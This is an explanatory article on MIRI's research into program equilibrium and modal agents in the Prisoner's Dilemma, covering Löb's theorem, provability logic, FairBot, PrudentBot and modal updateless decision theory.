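# MIRI's Work on Program Equilibrium and Modal Agents

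## Before 2013: cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, held a workshop at which six researchers developed a new class of these programs, called modal agents. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two modal agents can cooperate in a game where, according to the usual analysis, players should not. The two programs need not be copies of each other, and neither can be exploited. The proof combines the 1980s idea of treating programs as players with a 1955 theorem of mathematical logic.

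### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is one point better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each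 would most like to have both. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose, yet both would gain from a swap.

Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) gives three arguments for defecting, of which dominance is the strongest. The other two are that defection has the better worst case (0 rather than −1) and that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Playing the game a fixed number of times does not help, because the same reasoning applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can become an equilibrium when the players do not know how many rounds are left, but the one-shot game has no later rounds in which they could reward or punish each other.

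There was a dissenting argument. Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, much as two good students must get the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player should choose the first. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The trouble is that nothing in the table ties one player's choice to the other's. Howard proposed to supply the tie by replacing the people with programs, and took up a suggestion of the economist Ken Binmore, that each player should be able to read a complete description of the other. (Binmore himself thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.)

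### Submitting programs instead of moves

In the new game, player 1 submits a program A and player 2 submits a program B. A runs with B's source code as its input, B runs with A's, and each returns "cooperate" or "defect". The table above then gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs rather than moves.

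The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. But a program can also read another program's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced this possibility to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file. A program that Barasz and colleagues later named CliqueBot compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

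Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Both comparisons succeed, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 2 switches to any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so player 1's CliqueBot defects. Player 2 then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same holds for player 1, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

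The dominance argument still holds for moves, since defecting earns one point more when the opponent's move is held fixed. But a player who chooses a program cannot hold that move fixed, because it may depend on the program chosen. Against CliqueBot, DefectBot earns 0 and a second CliqueBot earns 2. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, so the new game does not guarantee cooperation.

A program that compares its opponent's text with its own cannot simply contain a quotation of its full text, because the quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on forever. Howard solved this by writing a list of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is the same passage again in quotation marks, so the quoted passage never has to contain a further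 copy. Howard printed a working version in the programming language BASIC. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine.

Howard imagined a tournament in which five DefectBots and five copies of this self-recognising program each play every other entrant once. With his payoffs, which give 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, each DefectBot scores 9 points and each self-recogniser 13. With the payoffs in the table above, each DefectBot would score 0 and each self-recogniser 8.

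Several people arrived at the same program. As Howard's article was going to press, he learned that Preston McAfee had obtained the result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the idea from McAfee and Howard through Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality to Tennenholtz, who named program equilibrium and defined it formally. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also proved folk theorems, which show that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to.

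### Brittle copies and endless simulations

CliqueBot's weakness is that it responds to another program's text rather than its behaviour. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of the program, and changing the quoted copy to match, produces a program that recognises itself but not the original. A population of such programs splits into groups whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, because of differences that have no effect on how they play.

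He suggested comparing only the subroutine each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would let otherwise different programs recognise each other. The subroutines would still have to match character for character. A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents. Barasz and colleagues objected that somebody must then work out in advance, outside the program, which opponents belong on the list.

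The obvious alternative is to find out what the opponent does by running it. Program A simulates B's play against A and responds accordingly. If B works the same way, A must simulate B simulating A simulating B, and neither program ever halts. Howard considered a cutoff. The program simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation has finished, and otherwise defects. That handles any opponent quick enough to finish in time. Two copies fail, however, because an opponent that is itself busy with an N-step simulation cannot finish within N steps, so both copies give up and defect. A larger N only produces a program that can predict the slower-witted ones below it, and Howard noted that no program would stand at the top of this hierarchy. (Much later work escapes the regress by having programs sometimes cooperate without simulating.)

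van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, tried a third approach, in which strategies depend directly on the opponent's output and the analyst looks for combinations of moves consistent with both strategies. Barasz and colleagues pointed out that there may be several such combinations or none. If each player's rule is "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one player copies and the other does the reverse, nothing fits. A program needs some procedure that settles on one move.

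### Proofs about proofs

A program can prove facts about another program without running it. Such proofs are usually written in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a list of axioms for the natural numbers that covers addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a computer can check it.

PA deals only with numbers, but numbers can encode text. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and every proof, so that "this sequence is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between numbers. The same coding turns "program A cooperates with program B" into a sentence of arithmetic. The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes this from PA ⊢ φ, which is a statement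 made outside PA that a proof of φ exists in PA. Because □φ is a sentence inside the system, PA's own proofs can use it as a step.

Coding also permits self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for any property of numbers that a formula of PA can express, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "the code number of G has this property". The lemma is the counterpart in logic of Howard's quotation trick.

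Three facts about □ do most of the work from here on.

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ is a particular number, and confirming that it encodes a proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out in PA.
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ then ψ", joined to a proof of φ, gives a proof of ψ.
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, now proved within PA.

Anyone who trusts PA believes every sentence of the form □φ → φ, which means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself proves such a sentence only when it also proves φ.

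**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it proves φ itself. To prove this, suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

1. PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first fact applied to one half of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second fact, used twice.
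4. PA ⊢ □L → □φ, since the third fact supplies □□L whenever □L holds.
5. PA ⊢ □L → φ, by line 4 and the assumption.
6. PA ⊢ L, because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
7. PA ⊢ □L, by the first fact.
8. PA ⊢ φ, by lines 5 and 7.

The argument resembles an old paradox that uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" to seemingly prove any φ. Here "provable" replaces "true", and the argument doesn't prove every φ because the step from line 4 to line 5 requires the assumption.

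Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA proves no contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

This limits what programs can prove about each other. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no PA proof would prove PA consistent, which PA cannot do. For example, PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against every opponent, but it cannot prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating.

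Adding the missing assumption as an axiom solves the problem. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, and PA+n continues the series. PA+1 has a short proof that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, because if it did, PA would also prove a contradiction, which the new axiom rules out. Anyone who already relies on PA has little reason to reject these axioms.

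Much of this reasoning never looks inside the sentences of arithmetic. It uses only the behaviour of □, and Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) isolates that part. The formulas of GL consist of propositional variables, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are

- all tautologies of propositional logic;
- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem in the form of a single formula.

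It has two rules of inference, which allow inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and □φ from φ. The third fact about □, that □φ → □□φ, doesn't have to be an axiom because it follows from the axioms and these rules.

Benja Fallenstein, one of the six workshop authors, later explained in *A primer on provability logic* why GL can safely replace PA in this area. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence formed by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. GL is also much easier to work with, because an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, while no algorithm can do the same for PA.

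Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as "cousin_it" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, applied this logic to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2010 he posted *AI cooperation in practice*, which tentatively claimed that two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate on finding a proof that both will return the same answer. He argued that this holds even if the programs use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. He added that he had been studying the subject for four days and that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Two years later he posted sections of a draft paper, *loebian cooperation version 2*, which claimed that such cooperation survives differences in coding style and comments, which defeat CliqueBot. The 2014 paper cites an unpublished draft by Slepnev as the first proof that a program will cooperate with itself if it cooperates exactly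 when it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

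## 2013 to 2014: FairBot, PrudentBot and the theory of modal agents

### The workshop and the paper

The Berkeley workshop was about how a system can reason about itself, and its programme included decision algorithms. MIRI (2013) planned for twelve people to attend from 3 to 11 April and for four of them to continue alone until 24 April. The four were Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder; Paul Christiano, a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley; and Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both engineers at Google. They wrote the paper with Patrick LaVictoire and Benja Fallenstein, who were both listed for the first part of the workshop. LaVictoire was a postdoctoral mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. MIRI's list put Fallenstein at the University of Vienna, but according to *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, a MIRI interview from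 later that year, Fallenstein had graduated from Vienna in mathematics and was researching models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University.

LaVictoire arrived with a draft that grew out of his attempt in April 2012 to formalise timeless decision theory, according to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result based on conversations with the contributors. Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of every computation that runs the same reasoning. LaVictoire's attempt produced Masquerade, a program that looked for other programs its opponent would provably cooperate with and imitated one that did well. In August 2012 Slepnev pointed out a fatal flaw that came from Löb's theorem. LaVictoire fixed it a month later by having Masquerade move up through successively stronger formal systems.

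At the workshop, LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade, and the participants' changes to Masquerade eventually led to modal agents. Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that computes how any two of these agents play against each other, and Christiano devised PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. MIRI also credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with unspecified contributions during the workshop. The participants soon called a match between two modal agents "modal combat".

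In June 2013, LaVictoire announced a preprint on LessWrong, describing the work as "a far cry from a practical approach" but a start. That December, Fallenstein found that the draft had not properly shown that two modal agents' moves depend only on their logical descriptions, and wrote the fixes. LaVictoire revised the paper and posted it to arXiv in January 2014.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the paper, followed at a workshop of AAAI-14, the 2014 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It includes FairBot and PrudentBot but omits the general theory of modal agents. It has the same six authors, with LaVictoire now listed first. By then he worked at the software company Quixey, and Fallenstein had joined MIRI.

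### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If X(Y) stands for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot, the definition is

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. It also requires a search through infinitely many possible proofs, which a real program could never finish if no proof existed. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore gave their agents an imaginary oracle that determines whether PA proves a sentence, and noted that programs with a large enough limit on proof length get the same results.

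FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true sentences. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. FairBot therefore never receives −1.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program might have a proof that the other cooperates, or neither proof might exist. For two identical copies, Löb's theorem quickly shows that they cooperate, because PA proves "if it is provable that FairBot cooperates with itself, then it does". But this argument makes it look as if it matters that the programs are copies, so the longer proof uses two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

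1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot thus has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The corresponding argument for mutual defection fails. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. PA cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof, so it cannot prove that FairBot₁ defects. LaVictoire called this asymmetry "subtle but essential".

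The five-line argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written. Two FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do two that encode formulas as numbers in different ways. They can even search for proofs in different systems, as long as the systems share a core in which the argument works. In an extreme example from LaVictoire and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate.

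### Why cooperating with CooperateBot counts as a fault

PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2. It could have defected and got 3.

LaVictoire and colleagues argued that people who see FairBot's refusal to exploit CooperateBot as a virtue are imagining CooperateBot as a person. They offered a deliberately silly counterexample. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you so ill that you go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, though it almost certainly won't mutate. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting your friends, which nobody feels obliged to do for a virus.

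Most of the world resembles the virus in this respect. Anything that affects you without predicting what you will do can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot in some suitably described game, and LaVictoire did not want an agent "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them". If the virus could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense, but then it would no longer be a CooperateBot. If you cared about the virus roughly as much as you care about your friends, your payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This second point also answers the moral worry about exploiting trusting players, because the payoffs already include any concern a player has for the other side.

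### PrudentBot

Christiano's PrudentBot applies two tests and cooperates only if the opponent passes both:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

With only the first test, PrudentBot would be FairBot. The DefectBot test screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot.

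FairBot passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and hence that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so the outcome depends only on the first test. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. Each bot's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's, as in the two-FairBot proof, so both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

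PrudentBot defects against some cautious opponents, such as a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Proving that this FairBot defects against DefectBot requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. When a reader of the preprint asked whether PrudentBots of different strengths cooperate, Barasz and colleagues answered that they do if the system each one uses for its DefectBot test can prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its cooperation test. The standard PrudentBot, which uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+1 for the DefectBot test, therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates with the standard version, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. Strengthening only the system for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable,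 so this seems the better version to submit.

Another reader of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues doubted that FairBot or PrudentBot would last in an evolving population. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot scores as well as the rest, so CooperateBots can accumulate until DefectBots arrive and exploit them. PrudentBots defect against CooperateBots but cooperate with FairBots, so a population of PrudentBots could drift into FairBots and then decline in the same way. CliqueBots are protected from this drift because they defect against any program whose code differs from their own.

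### The general definition

FairBot and PrudentBot both base their moves only on what certain formal systems can prove about the opponent's behaviour. Modal agents are the agents that work this way. To write PrudentBot's definition with a single □, note that PA+1 proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then φ". With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the definition becomes

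PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

In general, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a formula φ of GL such that, for every opponent Z,

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

φ must be fully modalised, meaning that every variable in it stands inside a □. The agent can then respond to what is provable about its opponent, but not directly to what the opponent does. The formula of a rank 0 agent refers only to how the opponent treats that agent. FairBot has rank 0, as do CooperateBot and DefectBot, whose formulas are "true" and "false". PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula also refers to how the opponent treats DefectBot. An agent's formula may refer only to other agents of lower rank, so the chain of references always ends.

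When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's move, so their definitions are circular. The approach of van der Hoek and colleagues had trouble with such definitions, which could have several solutions or none. The boxes in modal agents' formulas prevent both problems. By the fixed point theorem of provability logic, if a variable p occurs in φ only inside boxes, the equation p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that doesn't mention p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's produces an equation of this kind. Every match between modal agents therefore has one outcome, which depends only on the two formulas and the formulas of the agents they consult. This is the claim that Fallenstein repaired.

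A modal agent also acts the same way against any two opponents that provably behave alike, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because its action depends on the text of its opponent's source code.

### Calculating a match

The outcome of a match can be found without searching for any proofs. Picture a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world every sentence about the match is either true or false, and one rule governs the box:

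**□φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every lower world.**

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there, including □⊥. It represents the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0, so PA is consistent there but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent as well, and so on. PA proves a sentence about a match if the sentence is true at every world, and PA+n proves it if the sentence is true at world n and every higher world.

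In a match, each agent's move at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, so one can compute the moves in order, starting at world 0. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* includes a short proof that the moves eventually stop changing. Once φ is false at some world, □φ is false at every higher world, so a boxed sentence can change only once, from true to false. An agent's formula contains finitely many boxes, so its move can change only finitely often. If PA, PA+1 and all the later systems are consistent, the agent actually plays the move it settles on.

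In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and each row gives the moves of the agent named first.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defect |
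| PrudentBot with both tests in PA, against itself | C | D | D | D | Defect |

Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, where every boxed sentence is vacuously true. They cooperate at each later world because both cooperated at all earlier ones. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, but it defects from world 1 onward because DefectBot defected at world 0.

CooperateBot always passes PrudentBot's cooperation test. The DefectBot test requires "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" to be true at all lower worlds. CooperateBot never defects, so this sentence is true only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. The test succeeds at world 0, which has no lower worlds, and at world 1, whose only lower world is world 0. It fails from world 2 onwards, so PA+2 can prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but PA+1 cannot.

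The second row shows why the DefectBot test needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can, because its extra axiom excludes world 0, and FairBot defects at every other world. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against FairBot from world 1 onwards, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. It would also defect against its own copies, as the last row shows, because they too cooperate with DefectBot at world 0.

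The rule also settles the match in which one player copies and the other does the reverse, which had no solution when the players responded directly to each other's moves. Suppose FairBot plays a contrary agent, which cooperates exactly when PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. At world 0 FairBot cooperates and the contrary agent defects. At world 1 FairBot defects because the contrary agent defected at world 0, and the contrary agent defects again because FairBot cooperated there. From world 2 onwards the contrary agent cooperates, because FairBot defected at world 1, while FairBot continues to defect. FairBot gets 3 and the contrary agent gets −1.

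Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program automates these calculations. It also helped the group find new agents. Masquerade could not cooperate with the original FairBot, and LaVictoire reported that the group found nothing better until the program was available. But the method requires each agent's modal formula. An agent that had to search for proofs about unfamiliar code would be far slower. In the discussion of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues, one participant would not enter such an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament then running on LessWrong, because it would run out of time before finding the proofs it needed.

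### No agent of rank 0 can do PrudentBot's job

The definition of modal agents would be simpler if it did not let them consult other agents, but it would then cover only agents of rank 0. Theorem 4.10 of the 2014 paper shows that any modal agent of rank 0 that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

For the proof, let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ, and write CB for CooperateBot and FB for FairBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) is equivalent to φ(⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X(FB) is equivalent to φ(□X(FB)). If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, PA proves X(FB), and so it proves □X(FB). PA therefore proves that □X(FB) is equivalent to ⊤, which makes φ(□X(FB)) equivalent to φ(⊤). X then makes the same move against both opponents, so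 it cooperates with CooperateBot.

If FairBot cooperates with an agent, that agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by how they treat it, because both provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot distinguishes them by checking how they treat DefectBot.

A reader of the preprint proposed a rank-0 alternative that cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and does not prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". This agent cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot, so by the theorem it cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. Its proposer suggested that the fault might be FairBot's, because if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone and defecting against it would be the right move. FairBot cannot rule that case out, so on this view it punishes an agent for a sensible policy. The reply in the discussion with Barasz and colleagues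 was that, intuitively, a good decision theory ought to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. The theorem does not settle whether a rank-0 agent should give up that cooperation or give up exploiting CooperateBot.

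## 2014 to 2017: the search for an optimal agent

PrudentBot earns more than FairBot against CooperateBot and the same against FairBot and DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues asked whether some modal agent is the best, and left the question open. Among programs in general, no program can meet the most obvious definition of "best", because for any program X, an opponent could cooperate with every program except X. X would then do worse against that opponent than any other program would. A modal agent cannot identify X by its source code, but the 2014 paper describes three agents that cause problems for this definition even among modal agents.

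### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

TrollBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot and −1 from DefectBot, while PrudentBot gets 0 from both. No agent can get the best available payoff against both, because the only way to win TrollBot's cooperation is to cooperate with DefectBot, which loses a point. TrollBot defects against itself, since it doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, so any way of playing has an opponent that punishes it.

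JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always make the same move. But a program could recognise FairBot's source code, cooperate with it and defect against everything else. JustBot would cooperate with this program and get −1. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because modal agents cannot tell it apart from FairBot. A ranking based on matches between modal agents would therefore rank JustBot and FairBot equally, although only FairBot is safe against programs in general.

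WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each number K. In the chain of worlds used to calculate matches, WaitFairBot with number K defects at worlds 0 to K, whatever its opponent does. From world K+1 onwards, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every earlier world from K onwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to get cooperation from WaitFairBot when K is large enough. The agent's move against DefectBot settles at some world. If K is larger than that, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at world K, because WaitFairBot has defected at every lower world, just as DefectBot would. WaitFairBot then never cooperates with it. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) does cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but fails against those with a larger K.

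Barasz and colleagues thought that PrudentBot might still be good enough in practice, since nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal version of this argument. They also suggested an agent slightly outside the modal framework, which would cooperate if it could prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent is unexploitable. GL cannot express unexploitability because it is a claim about every possible opponent.

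### Modal UDT

Slepnev and Fallenstein instead started from a general rule for making decisions, updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of online discussions among Yudkowsky, Slepnev, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the best overall results, including the effects of other people's predictions of what it will do. For example, paying a blackmailer can look like the better action once the threat has arrived, but a known policy of never paying gives blackmailers little reason to make threats.

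In the autumn of 2014, Slepnev expressed UDT in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which the forum now dates to 2017. In a comment on it, Fallenstein defined a decision problem as a list of formulas, one for each possible outcome, that specify how the outcome depends on the agent's action. The agent is also a list of formulas, one for each action, but every variable in them must be inside a box. The environment can therefore run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the environment.

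Modal UDT chooses its action as follows:

1. Go through the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. Take the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome follows".
3. If there is no such proof for any outcome, take a default action.

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10 and considers the $5 option first. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, including the one for "if I take $5, I get $10", so the agent takes $5. At world 1 that boxed sentence is false, because at world 0 the agent took $5 and got $5. "If I take $10, I get $10" is true at every world, so from world 1 onwards the agent takes $10.

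If the agent considers taking $10 first, it takes $10 at every world. PA then also proves "if I take $5, I get $10", because an if-then statement is true when its "if" part is false. MIRI's researchers called this a spurious counterfactual. It is harmless here because the agent has already acted on the proof about taking $10.

### A Newcomb problem

In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. UDT's supporters want an agent that takes only the closed box and gets the million.

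In a version of Newcomb's problem for modal agents, the predictor fills the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. An agent that always takes one box gets the million. Modal UDT's behaviour depends on which action it considers first and which system it searches for proofs in. Each cell in the table gives the number of boxes taken and the state of the closed box.

| Considered first | Agent's system | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
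|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | PA | One, full | Two, full | Two, empty | One, empty | Default, empty |
| Two boxes | PA | Two, full | Two, empty | One, empty | One, empty | One, empty |
| Two boxes | PA+1 | Two, full | Two, empty | One, empty | Two, empty | Two, empty |

The agent that considers one box first takes one box at world 0. At world 1 it takes both, because it has never taken two boxes and so nothing has contradicted "if I take two boxes, I get $1,001,000". From then on PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box, and the closed box is empty at every higher world. At world 2 the agent takes both boxes again and gets $1,000. At world 3 it acts on "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", which was true at world 0, so it takes one box and gets nothing. By world 4 every sentence it could rely on has a counterexample, so it takes its default action.

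Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, found the same thing in February 2015, when they extended Barasz and Herreshoff's program to handle modal UDT. They thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard, but the program's answer led them to find the mistake in their proof.

Using PA+n for the agent, the predictor or both does not get the agent the $1 million. While the closed box is full, nothing contradicts "if I take two boxes, I get $1,001,000", so the agent eventually takes both boxes and the predictor's proof fails permanently.

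### When modal UDT is optimal

On consecutive days in November 2014, Fallenstein posted an impossibility result and an optimality result on MIRI's research forum. Both concern "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it.

The impossibility result adapts an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. For any modal agent, there is an "evil" problem that computes which action that agent takes and rewards only the other actions. That agent always loses, while some agent that takes the same action in every problem wins. The problem is still fair, because any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

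The optimality result allows a different axiom for each problem. For any fair problem, there is a true axiom that lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The axiom lists the outcome of each action, so modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It cannot first prove that some action leads to a better outcome, because everything it proves is true and no better outcome is available.

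Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein then proved: on a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival whose action and outcome its proof system can establish. Fallenstein and Herreshoff also showed that PA+n is enough, without special axioms, if n is large. This fits the chain of worlds, where every move eventually settles and PA+n excludes the worlds below n. But no single n works for every fair problem, because modal UDT with any given n has its own evil problem.

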